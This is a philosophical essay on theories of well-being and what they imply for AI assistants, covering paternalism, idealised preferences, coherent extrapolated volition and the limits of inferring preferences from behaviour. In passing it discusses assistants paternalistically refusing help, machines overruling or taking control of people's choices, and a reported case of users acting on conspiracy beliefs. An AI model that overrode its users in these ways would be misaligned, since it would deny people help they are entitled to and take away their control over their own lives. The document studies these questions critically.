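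The answer deals well with alienation, apart from one kind of case. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, and he sees nothing good in turning radios on. If this disposition counts as a want, then satisfying it has as little to do with his good as Ann's job does with hers. Fanciullo concludes that wants matter to well-being only if they involve some feeling of attraction, and Heathwood has argued for much the same restriction. Preference theorists can accept it without losing much, but it makes learning from behaviour harder for a machine, because Quinn's man turns on radios as reliably as an enthusiast would.

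The answer deals less well with authority, because "deciding what is good for her" has two meanings. It can mean determining what *is* good for her, which her wants do on a preference theory, or deciding what happens to her, which someone who serves her wants may still do in her place. Heathwood imagines that he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He also wants to feel well and go hiking, and eating the pie would frustrate these wants. A robot informed of the allergy could satisfy more of his wants by snatching the plate. If he knew about the allergy and reached for the pie anyway, snatching it would still satisfy more of his wants, but the robot would be overruling an informed choice.

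A person can also choose against her own good without making a mistake. Heathwood quotes Robert Adams's example of someone who tells the truth, or refuses to abase herself, though it harms her greatly and benefits nobody else. If whatever she most wanted were best for her, her choice could not be a sacrifice. Heathwood avoids that conclusion by treating well-being as the sum of a person's satisfied wants minus her frustrated ones. The outcome she most prefers may then have a lower total than another. But a robot that aimed at the highest total would have a reason to stop her from telling the truth, even though it was relying only on her own wants.

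Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1971) defined it more narrowly, as interference with someone's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to her "welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests, or values". Because this list includes values as well as welfare, a robot that snatches the pie is paternalistic whether it acts on the man's wants or on a doctor's idea of his health. Russell's machine would usually let the man keep his pie, because he probably knows more about his preferences than the machine does. But this reason for deferring to him, unlike a right to decide, weakens as the machine learns more about him.

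Preference theorists have a stronger position on pluralism, since a system that serves wants doesn't have to rank a monk's life against a banker's. Their approach also leaves less room for abuse of power, because nobody has to write a list of goods. But designers still decide how the system infers wants from behaviour, how it weighs a strong want against several weak ones, and which wants it dismisses as mistakes. If they wrongly treat requests made after midnight as unreliable, everyone who works nights will get worse help. A system can also shape the wants it then satisfies.

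### The man who counts grass

The man who counts blades of grass comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He is clever enough to earn a living by solving hard mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting the grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls thought we would first look for some other explanation, such as a fear of people. But he accepted that if the man can enjoy nothing else, and nothing will change this, a good life for him would centre on counting grass.

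Some preference theorists hope to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the man would lose interest if he had full and vivid information about the alternatives. Heathwood doesn't see why the man would have to. He might learn exactly what friendship and mathematics are like and still go back to his lawn. Anyone certain that he wouldn't may be assuming that clear thinking includes losing interest in worthless things, which would reintroduce an objective standard.

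The other option is to accept that the man is no worse off for wanting what he wants. One can think that he is wasting his talent, or that his life is rather ugly, but not that it is bad for *him*. This is easier to believe because he enjoys himself. Richard Kraut gives the example of a fanatic who hires a fleet of trucks so that he can knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard suggests a harder version, in which the fanatic gets no pleasure from knocking them down. If he also feels no attraction to doing so, he is like the man with the radios, and a preference theorist can agree that it does him no good.

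The two theories therefore disagree about people who find a worthless activity truly appealing. A preference theorist can tell the grass-counter that he is missing something only if he wants it or would want it. This restriction protects him from a foreign standard, but it also prevents the theorist from saying that his life is bad for him. People who are sure that his life is going badly have to judge it by a standard he rejects.

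### Someone who wants to be badly off

Heathwood also describes someone who hates herself so much that she wants only to be badly off. If she is badly off, her only want is satisfied, so on a desire theory she is not badly off. If she is not badly off, her only want is frustrated, so she is badly off.

Other wants don't necessarily remove the contradiction. Suppose that well-being is the total of a person's satisfied wants minus her frustrated ones, weighted by strength, and that she is badly off if the total is below zero. Let n be the total from everything else she wants, and s the strength of her want to be badly off. Then:

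- if she is badly off, her total is n + s
- if she is not badly off, her total is n − s

If n is 2 and s is 5, the first total is 7, which would mean she is not badly off after all, and the second is −3, which would mean she is. The same contradiction arises whenever n is at least −s but less than s. It disappears only if the rest of her life is going well enough, or badly enough, to outweigh this one want.

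A preference theorist can compare this to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), which has led few people to give up on truth. But self-hatred raises a more practical problem. Someone who hates herself usually wants particular things, such as to fail an exam or lose her friends. If she wants them for their own sake and strongly enough, a desire theorist has to count them as good for her, and an assistant that served her wants would help her fail the exam.

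Premise 4 is least convincing for such wants. They nearly always conflict with other wants the person has, and a preference theorist can appeal to those. But even if there were no conflicting wants, most people would think that a friend should refuse to help her satisfy them. Some would deny that he was imposing anything on her, and others would say that he was right to impose.

### The counter-charge

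Consider a nun who believes that her good lies in being close to God, whether or not she wants to be. For a year she wanted only to leave the convent, and she thinks prayer was good for her even then. A preference theorist has to tell her that she is mistaken, because on that theory prayer is good for her only if she wants it.

The theory that produces this verdict implies that a thing is good for a person if and only if that person wants it for its own sake. It applies even to people who reject it. The nun rejects it and, we can suppose, would still reject it after long reflection. The theory therefore seems to be a categorical standard, imposed on her in exactly the sense that preference theorists complain about.

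The natural reply is that the theory makes the nun's good depend on her preferences but leaves those preferences to her, so it doesn't prescribe prayer, money or anything else. Fanciullo's distinction between two versions of the desire theory clarifies this reply. On the first, the combination of wanting to pray and praying is good for her. She might see no value in that combination, because she thinks the praying is what matters. On the second, the praying itself is good for her because she wants to pray. She and the preference theorist then agree that praying is good for her and disagree only about the reason.

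This works as long as she wants to pray. For the year in which she didn't, the form affects the content, and the theorist reaches a verdict she rejects. He could answer that she still wanted, in some deeper way, to have lived faithfully. That may be true of many nuns, but if this one only *believed* that prayer was good for her, he would have no such desire to appeal to.

He might try to let people choose the form as well, so that each person's good is whatever she believes it to be. But this rule would also apply to everyone, and the nun would reject it too, since she thinks people can be wrong about their good. Any general theory of well-being will apply to some people who don't accept it. Fanciullo notes that an odd enough person could be found for any theory, but he doesn't think this is always intolerable. If someone doesn't value the satisfaction of her desires, even though it involves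 things that attract her, we can reasonably tell her that it is good for her anyway. This is very different from telling Ann that she benefits from a religion that only shames her.

The counter-charge therefore succeeds against anyone who objects to categorical standards as such, though the theories still differ in how much they prescribe. Objectivists leave a good deal open too, since chess and football would both count as play on Finnis's list of goods. But a hermit who has never wanted friends falls short on almost any list, whereas on a preference theory he may be missing nothing.

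### Judging without interfering

Objectivists can also reply that having a view about someone's good doesn't entitle anyone to interfere with her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's own good is never sufficient reason to force her to do something, though others may reason with her, persuade her or plead with her. Mill held this even though he thought people could be wrong about their own good, since some pleasures were better than others and many people chose the worse ones. An objectivist can similarly say that Ebenezer is living badly and that nobody may force him to live differently.

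This is a good reply to the authority version, at least where that version concerns a person's right to choose. It doesn't address alienation, because Ann is no better off if someone politely tells her that her religion is good for her and does nothing more.

It is also unclear how much Mill's distinction limits what an AI assistant may do, since assistants seldom force anyone to do anything. If an assistant refuses, for a student's own good, to write her essay, it doesn't interfere with her liberty of action, because she can write it herself or ask someone else. By Gerald Dworkin's definition, the refusal isn't paternalism. Sparks and Wright use the word more broadly, to cover a machine that refuses to assist people as well as one that hinders them. Their usage seems better if most assistants follow the same standard, because the student will then have few other places to get help.

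Persuasion is a bigger worry, since most people in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they followed the chatbot's advice. Mill was thinking of people who argue with each other and hear other opinions. An assistant that only gave advice could still spread a mistaken view of the good life widely, so his distinction doesn't answer the power version of the charge.

Gabriel and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They think the principles governing an assistant include laws and norms as well as ethical standards, and are best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation in society. This would take the choice of principles away from the company that builds the assistant. A user who disliked a particular principle might still accept the procedure that produced it, and the principle's authority would then rest on something she accepts. But she might not accept the procedure either, and Rawls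 would have doubted that even a fair procedure could produce agreement about what makes a life good.

### Autonomy as one of the goods

An objectivist can go further than Mill and count running one's own life as part of what makes it go well. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes an objective list that includes autonomy, pleasure, friendship, significant achievement and knowledge of important matters. Heathwood, in another introduction to the subject, includes freedom in a sample list. On such a theory, overruling someone always harms her in some way, and a system that aimed at her good would have to weigh that harm.

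However, other goods can outweigh a loss of autonomy. Suppose that overruling a person's decision would lower her autonomy by 3 and improve her health by 5. If the two goods count equally, the system should overrule her. But when a person claims a right to decide, her claim does not depend on her autonomy being worth more than the gain in health.

A system that promoted autonomy might even have to restrict it. Sherlock, who takes a drug against his own judgement, would probably control more of his life over the next 40 years if someone hid the drug today. He might welcome this, and could ask the assistant in advance not to help him buy more. That would meet the demand for actual consent, though he might withdraw the request when he next wanted the drug. If he never made the request, the value of autonomy would not by itself rule out interfering.

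Some people also don't want much autonomy, like the user who is glad to hand most of her decisions to an assistant. She might see autonomy as something the list imposes on her, even though it was included to protect her from imposition.

### The endorsement constraint

Another way to protect people is to hold that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person endorses it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for this condition in his lectures *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990). He held that if a misanthrope is much loved but thinks love is worthless, the love does little for his life. Other philosophers call this condition the endorsement constraint. It allows goods to be objective, because endorsing something worthless does not make it good, but it also implies that forcing a good on someone who rejects it does not benefit them.

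Dworkin argued against what he called critical paternalism, which aims to give people a better life than the one they think good. He objected less to making people wear seat belts, since most people already want to stay alive.

The constraint gives a clear answer to the alienation version. Ann doesn't endorse her job, family or religion, so she gains nothing from them. But it rules out less interference than Dworkin wanted. If someone is about to spend ten years on something worthless, we might improve his life by stopping him and letting him choose something else he endorses. The constraint allows this because we would only be removing one of his options, not giving him anything against his will.

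People also change their minds. Someone might resent her piano lessons at 10, be grateful for them at 30 and think them a waste at 50. If only her attitude at the time counts, the lessons did nothing for her as a child, however glad she was later. If later approval counts, then parents, governments and machines may force things on people who will eventually be grateful. Dworkin allowed some compulsion of this kind, provided that it was brief, that people could still judge the result for themselves, and that their approval did not come from brainwashing or fear. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) criticises these limits as arbitrary. It also faults him for concentrating on people's deepest convictions, when many convictions are fairly unreflective and the law inevitably helps to shape them. An assistant that people talk to every day might shape their convictions more than the law does, and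 could then cite their approval as evidence that it had done them good.

The pluralism version of the charge also applies to Dworkin's view. He later defended liberal politics by appealing to an account of dignity as part of living well. Clayton (2014), in *Liberal Equality*, raises the Rawlsian worry that basing politics on ethics in this way threatens citizens' political autonomy, since some of them will reasonably reject the ethics. The nun could make the same complaint about the endorsement constraint. She thinks prayer did her good in the year she wanted to leave, and she would still say so even if she had also stopped endorsing prayer that year.

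### Hybrid theories

Hybrid theories make a person's own attitude one of two conditions for her good. According to Woodard, they usually hold that something is part of a person's well-being if and only if, and because, she engages with it and it is objectively good. For Shelly Kagan, engaging means enjoying, so a person is well off when she has good things in her life and takes pleasure in them. Joseph Raz thinks well-being consists in succeeding at worthwhile goals, and Kraut thinks a person must love something worth loving and be related to it in the right way.

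*On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) connects hybrid theories with G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have separately. Enjoying a friendship could therefore be good for someone even if neither the enjoyment nor the friendship would do her any good on its own. Hurka questions the usual understanding of hybrid theories as a combination of subjective and objective views.

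The table compares the theories' verdicts on three cases. It assumes an objective list that includes friendship and religion but not pleasure.

| Is this good for the person? | Preference-satisfaction theory | Objective list | Hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendship that she wants and enjoys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ann's religion, which leaves her cold | No | Yes | No |
| Counting grass, which the man loves | Yes | No | No |

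A hybrid theorist never has to tell anyone that something she hates is good for her. This fully answers Ann's complaint but not the grass-counter's, because the theorist may still tell someone that what she loves does her no good. He needs an objective standard to decide which things are worth loving, and people may reject that standard or distrust whoever writes it.

There is also some doubt that both conditions are necessary. Brad Hooker, whom Woodard quotes, imagines a man, Ajay, who begins to savour a particular drink every night before bed. The drink serves no worthwhile goal, yet Ajay's life seems slightly better for it. Hooker thinks that achievements can likewise benefit someone who never sought them. Woodard points out that a hybrid theorist can deny this, much as a hedonist denies that unenjoyed achievements benefit anyone. The denial is harder to accept in Ajay's case, since most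 people would agree that the drink benefits him.

Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, make the combination looser. They hold that part of a hybrid good's value depends on a person's favouring it, even if nothing warrants her attitude, and part depends on its objective features. Someone who thinks of well-being this way could say that Ajay's drink does him a little good because he likes it, and that a friendship he likes just as much does him more. They could also tell the grass-counter that his life contains some good for him but could contain more, which he may find easier to accept than being told it contains none.

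### A thinner account of the good

Sparks and Wright, who favour an Aristotelian assistant, consider several of these objections. They mention the response that a machine which really understood the human good might be entitled to coerce or manipulate people, since it would make them do only what they would approve of if they were fully rational. Ebenezer might one day be glad that the machine had made him see his friends. They prefer to reply that machines must keep learning about the good from people, but this only partly answers the worry about paternalism.

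Their simplest reply to that worry is that nobody wants an AI system to help people do harm, so the system needs some idea of what is good for people. They concede that this doesn't justify a full Aristotelian theory, because a thinner account might be enough. In their example, based on Mill, the assistant would defer to people's own decisions about what is good unless those decisions would harm others. Harm would mean damage to interests that rights protect because those interests concern the essentials of well-being. They note that this would not fully satisfy Rawls, since it still relies on some view of the good, but it would be less paternalistic. A thin version of Aristotle might also work, though they think it would differ little from Mill's or Kant's liberalism.

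Thinning the account reduces the problems of pluralism and power, since people disagree less about what counts as harming someone than about how to live, and designers have fewer judgements to get wrong. But it is a large concession, because it removes most of what distinguished the Aristotelian assistant from one that serves preferences. Ebenezer harms nobody else by working too hard, so under the rule based on Mill the assistant would defer to him and help him get richer. It could also write the essay for the student who wants only a certificate, unless handing it in wronged her classmates or her teacher. To do anything about Ebenezer's loneliness, even just to ask whether he has called his sister lately, the assistant needs a fuller view of his good than the thin account provides.

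## Idealised preferences

Ebenezer doesn't want friends, so an assistant that serves his wants has no obvious reason to mention his sister. But he may never have found out what friendship is like, and he might want it if he did. Most preference theorists think this matters to his good. They appeal to a person's idealised preferences rather than her actual ones, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and reasoned better. An assistant that aimed to satisfy these preferences could criticise a person's choices while still taking its standard from her.

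### Gin, petrol and pineapple

Bernard Williams gave the usual example in his essay "Internal and External Reasons". A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to mix what is in the bottle with tonic and drink it, yet this would plainly be bad for him. A preference theorist can explain why without mentioning health. The man wants the contents of the bottle only because he wants gin, and drinking petrol won't give him gin.

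The same explanation applies to the Claude users who ended relationships over imaginary conspiracies. Someone who drops a friend because she believes he is spying on her wants to get away from a spy. If he never spied on her, she has lost a friend without getting what she wanted.

People can be wrong about how to get what they want, and they can also misjudge things that they want for their own sake. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. He also imagines that he has no desire for pineapple, although he would love it if he tasted it. If only present wants counted, the marriage would be good for her and the pineapple would not be good for him.

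Murphy (1999) notes a "remarkable consensus" among desire theorists that a person's good depends on what she would desire in some hypothetical situation. They disagree about what that situation is.

### Three ways to correct a person's wants

John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy excluded some of a person's wants. Harsanyi distinguished the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He thought that when we say someone wants something bad for them, we can only mean that it conflicts with what they want at some deeper level.

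The condition about the person's state of mind is vague. Calm is probably the best state for buying a house, but less clearly the best for deciding whether to forgive a brother.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, blames or pressures her. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure, which he summed up as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

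Brandt thought that early deprivation could leave people with exaggerated desires. Suppose Ebenezer grew up hungry and his love of money comes from a lingering fear of going hungry again. If he kept reminding himself that he could live on his savings for several lifetimes, the desire might fade. If it didn't, it would pass Brandt's test, whatever its origins.

Facts can also change a desire without showing that it was mistaken. In an example adapted from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, someone who vividly pictured what happens to food after people swallow it might no longer want to have dinner with her friends. She would have learned nothing to suggest that the dinner would be less enjoyable than she had hoped.

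Peter Railton's version allows for informed and uninformed people needing different things. A visitor to a city might need a map that someone who knew every street would not want. Railton therefore asks what a person would want his actual self to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers often call this informed self an ideal adviser. On such a view, as Norlin (1995) puts it, asking what is good for me means asking what my adviser would have me pursue.

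Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

Murphy points out that Railton requires full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts. The difference matters for an AI system, which might have most of the established facts about dehydration but will never know everything about Lonnie.

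### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to AI. He was thinking of a future system powerful enough to decide what happens to humanity, and he didn't want its programmers to make that decision for everyone.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. One could tell him where the diamond is, let him look inside the boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him be disappointed so that he chooses more carefully next time.

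For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky suggests working out what people would want under four conditions:

- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill him.
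- They have grown up further together, so that they have argued with and influenced each other instead of reflecting alone.

The system would act only where it can predict the resulting wishes reasonably well and people's wishes agree. Agreement requires more than a majority, since a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might block a weak and confused one held by 60%. The programmers would have no extra vote, although Yudkowsky admits that their choice of starting procedure would greatly affect the result.

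He names three things that can go wrong with such a prediction. "Spread" means that what a person would want depends on chance or on things the system can't calculate. "Muddle" means her wishes conflict, as when she would reject a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her. She might agree at once, agree only after a long education, or find it incomprehensible.

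When a preference belongs to people's remote future selves, Yudkowsky is more willing to let the system act on it to prevent things than to promote them. Suppose those future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop them from destroying it all.

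Yudkowsky sets a stricter rule for friends. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision stands, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering. But Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a genie that grants wishes. He thinks a genie that warned Fred that a wish was deadly and then granted it anyway would not be helping. This leaves a powerful system some room to overrule an explicit request based on a prediction that Fred cannot check.

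The proposal is also more of a goal than a method. Yudkowsky writes that the AI takes what it knows of Fred's mind, does "something complicated" and arrives at Fred's volition. He presented the whole idea as provisional and said he had already needed to revise it two days after writing it.

The online post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. With enough education, the hunter-gatherer might come to care about the puzzle too. It would be odd to say that he had wanted to solve it all along, or that anyone who helped him hunt had misunderstood what he wanted.

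### Comparing whole lives

An ideal adviser who compares two lives has to know what each would be like for the person living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this requirement is unworkable. Describing a life to the adviser is not enough, because someone who has never cared about the things that matter in that life may not understand what it is like to care about them.

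The adviser might instead experience each life in turn, but earlier lives would then affect how she experienced later ones. For example, if she remembered the first kisses of earlier lives, the first kiss of a later life would not feel like a first kiss. Erasing her memory between lives would solve this problem, but she would have to recover the memories at the end to compare the lives. By then she would have been many people who judged things differently, and it is unclear whose judgement she should use.

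Connie Rosati made a related objection in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in the viewpoints of all the people someone might become. If a young woman is deciding whether to enter a convent, it would include both the view she would have as a nun and the view she would have if she stayed outside. The nun might feel the presence of God in the silence of the chapel, where the other woman would feel only boredom. An adviser can't feel both at once. An adviser with a temperament of her own will find one of these lives easier to appreciate, and her advice will reflect this.

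A preference theorist might reply by accepting that neither life is better for the young woman when differently informed versions of her would give different advice. Or he might stop asking any single person to compare the lives. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* proposes judging each life by how the person feels about it while she is leading it. Life in the convent would then be as good for her as it seemed to her as a nun. But we would still need a common scale to compare the nun's contentment with that of the woman she would otherwise have become.

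Neither objection shows that information is useless. Lonnie's adviser needs to know only about milk and dehydration, and most people who ask an assistant for help are not choosing between whole lives. The objections are a bigger problem for Russell, who wants machines to predict which life a person would prefer. If there is no standpoint from which the person could compare two lives fairly, the machine may sometimes have nothing to predict.

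### Why listen to the improved self

Even if an ideal adviser could exist, it is not obvious why anyone should follow her advice. Rosati argued that the judgements of a fully informed self might have no authority for the actual person. Information leaves many of a person's motives unchanged, and the person may not want to be guided by them. For example, a shy man might admire courage and hope to become braver, but a version of him who knew everything and was just as shy might advise him to stay at home.

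Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates him, so his informed self would take them into account. Yudkowsky's condition about the people we wish we were has a similar purpose. This helps the shy man, but it requires someone to decide how much his wish to be brave should count against his wish to avoid parties.

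In 1994, Sobel raised the more disturbing possibility that the adviser might see her actual self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that such a limited life was not worth living. The adviser would then want her actual self to die, even though her actual self might be enjoying life.

Railton's adviser has some reason to be kinder, because he asks what he would want if he were about to be in the actual person's position. But he would still judge that position with an expert's tastes. We can't solve this by requiring him to want whatever is best for his actual self, because his wants are supposed to determine what is best for that self.

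### The case for actual desires

Idealising would be unnecessary if a theory based on actual desires could explain why the petrol is bad for the man. Many philosophers think it can't, but Heathwood (2005) argues in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that it can, provided we separate what is good in itself from what is good all things considered.

His main example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a polluted river. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 4, and that the resulting illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 10. His total is 4 − 10 = −6 if he drinks and −4 if he doesn't, so he is better off staying thirsty. The calculation uses only desires he actually has or will have.

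Heathwood accepts that quenching the thirst is good for the man in itself. This sounds strange only if we forget the illness. Similarly, someone who skips the dentist avoids pain but later gets toothache, so he is usually worse off. If he were going to die straight after the appointment anyway, skipping it would be better for him.

Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted. Someone who orders a gadget after watching late-night advertisements gains nothing if they no longer want it when it arrives. If they are delighted with it, Heathwood thinks they have benefited, however manipulative the advertising was, unless they spent money they needed for something else.

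This approach can also handle the pineapple example. A life in which someone tries pineapple and loves it contains a satisfied desire that his present life lacks. An assistant could compare the desires he would actually have in each life, without asking what an ideal adviser would recommend. For the same reason, it could suggest that Ebenezer visit his sister if it predicted that he would come to want her company and would have more of what he wanted overall.

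But the comparison is no longer limited to what Ebenezer wants now, and the prediction may be as hard to make as one about an informed version of him. Heathwood himself thinks the simple theory is probably false, because of desires about remote events. In an example of Derek Parfit's, someone meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes that he recovers. If he does, and she never hears of it, her desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that her own life has gone any better.

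### Enoch's question

Enoch (2005) asks in *Why idealize?* what reason a preference theorist could have for correcting people's preferences. He compares this to maintaining a watch. People charge the battery and clean the mechanism because a watch in good condition is more likely to show the right time, and the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to charge the battery, because a watch with a dying battery would still be right.

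On a preference theory, things are good for a person because she wants them, so there is no independent fact about what is good for her that her wants could get right or wrong. Enoch therefore thinks that a preference theorist who trusts informed wants more than uninformed ones must explain why. If the theorist says that informed wants are a better guide to what is good for her, he has admitted that something is good for her independently of her wants, which is what an objective theorist believes.

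The preference theorist might answer that idealising gives more plausible verdicts, as it does about the sweetheart and the pineapple. Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to fit the same verdicts, so a good theory needs some further reason behind it. Or the preference theorist might point out that people do try to imagine their options clearly before they trust their own desires. Enoch agrees, but thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to discover.

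Enoch leaves preference theorists one reply. They could say that our ordinary assumptions about value are confused and offer an improved way of thinking that keeps whatever is worth keeping. Many defenders of idealisation, including Brandt and Railton, present their theories in roughly this spirit. Enoch allows that his objection doesn't refute them, so his conclusion is less sweeping than it first appears.

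Sobel (2009) replies that there is an independent fact, but it is a fact about the option. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best might rinse her mouth between samples and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't count against whichever flavour she tries first. These precautions help her find out what each flavour tastes like without presupposing that one is already the best for her, and the people running the test can take them without knowing which she will choose.

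Sobel argues that information does the same for larger choices. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage, so in a sense she doesn't want the marriage she would get. If a person's good depends on whether she wants something, it is natural to ask whether she wants the thing as it really is. Sobel also denies that correcting someone's wants must alienate her from her own good. Travellers happily ask local people where to eat, and don't feel threatened by the desires they form after hearing the answer.

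This reply gives preference theorists a reason to correct false forecasts and helps them decide which facts matter. The woman who stops wanting company at dinner after thinking about digestion hasn't learned anything about how the dinner would feel, so the reply doesn't support that sort of correction. It also doesn't explain why a person's wants should count for more when she is calm.

It also assumes that each option can be forecast accurately, which Sobel himself had questioned with the example of the first kisses. He acknowledges that this and other objections remain unanswered but still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible. Enoch was not persuaded and responded with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

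Enoch assumes that theories based on actual desires have hopeless implications, which is why preference theorists feel they have to idealise desires. If Heathwood is right about the polluted river, they have less need to idealise.

### What behaviour can't show

Philosophers can suppose that a person reasons perfectly and ask what they would want, but a machine has to start from what the person does and separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a machine can't do this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

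They explain a person's behaviour by two things. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much she wants it. Her planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her good sense, biases and bad habits. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

where π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing to gain from watching her for longer.

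Suppose that Ebenezer turns down his sister's invitation and works late. Let R be 1 for whatever he actually does in a situation and 0 for anything else he could have done. Each of these explanations then predicts his behaviour exactly:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational | R | Takes the action with the highest reward | He works late |
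| He is anti-rational | −R | Takes the action with the lowest reward | He works late |
| He has a fixed habit | Nothing: every reward is 0 | Does the same whatever the rewards are | He works late |

If a man working in his office is rational, an assistant should leave him to his work. If he is anti-rational, he always does what he least wants, so the assistant should get him out of the office. If he acts only out of habit and has no preferences, he doesn't care what the assistant does.

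When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that predicts everything Ebenezer does must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations in the table needs only this description and a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

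A believable explanation would probably be longer. Perhaps Ebenezer would like to see his sister, but he overestimates how much his business needs him and gives in to whatever seems urgent. The program would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it affects him. Experiments suggest that such details are complicated. In one, how much people were willing to pay for things depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite such evidence for a conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, but don't claim to have proved it.

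They proved that simplicity can't separate an explanation from its opposite. If someone has found the right planner and reward function for Ebenezer, putting a minus sign in front of both gives the same behaviour and hardly lengthens the program. The proof depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation was very short. It covers languages that can express simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, in a few lines.

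Designers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people are more likely to choose an action the more they want it, with some random error. This rules out the anti-rational Ebenezer, but it leads to wrong inferences about people who keep making the same mistake. Designers could also assume that regret usually indicates a mistake, or that some wants are much more common than others.

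People must make similar assumptions about each other, since they often agree about what someone wanted and where he went wrong. But the agreement is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

Knowing how someone thinks could reduce the guesswork in inferring what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Someone who could inspect her decision procedure might see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, though they would first have to work out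 what each part of it represented.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's view that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison may be too strong, because what Alice wants seems to be a fact about her, and scientists often need assumptions to discover hidden facts. But a machine with the wrong assumptions could work against her and take all her behaviour as confirmation that it was helping.

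Correct assumptions bring a different danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that fully understood an irrational person's wants could often satisfy them better by taking control of her behaviour. Their description of wants and planners doesn't include her interest in governing herself, so designers would have to add it separately.

### Reasoning well and wanting well

Whether idealising preferences imposes a standard on people depends on what it corrects. It can correct the errors of reasoning that Hume recognised, such as relying on false beliefs or choosing means that defeat one's own ends. It can also correct the ends themselves, which Kant thought reason could judge.

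Correcting the man who mistakes petrol for gin requires only norms of reasoning, which have authority over him because he wants gin. He would be furious with anyone who respected his wishes by handing him the glass. Even someone who rejects a correction may accept the grounds for it. For example, Fred might refuse to consider that he had chosen the wrong box, but he would still be indignant when he found it empty.

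It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of norm a correction uses. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a man who would rather suffer agony on any future Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and his preferences are consistent. Most people think he is irrational, but correcting him requires a norm about what to want, namely that the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

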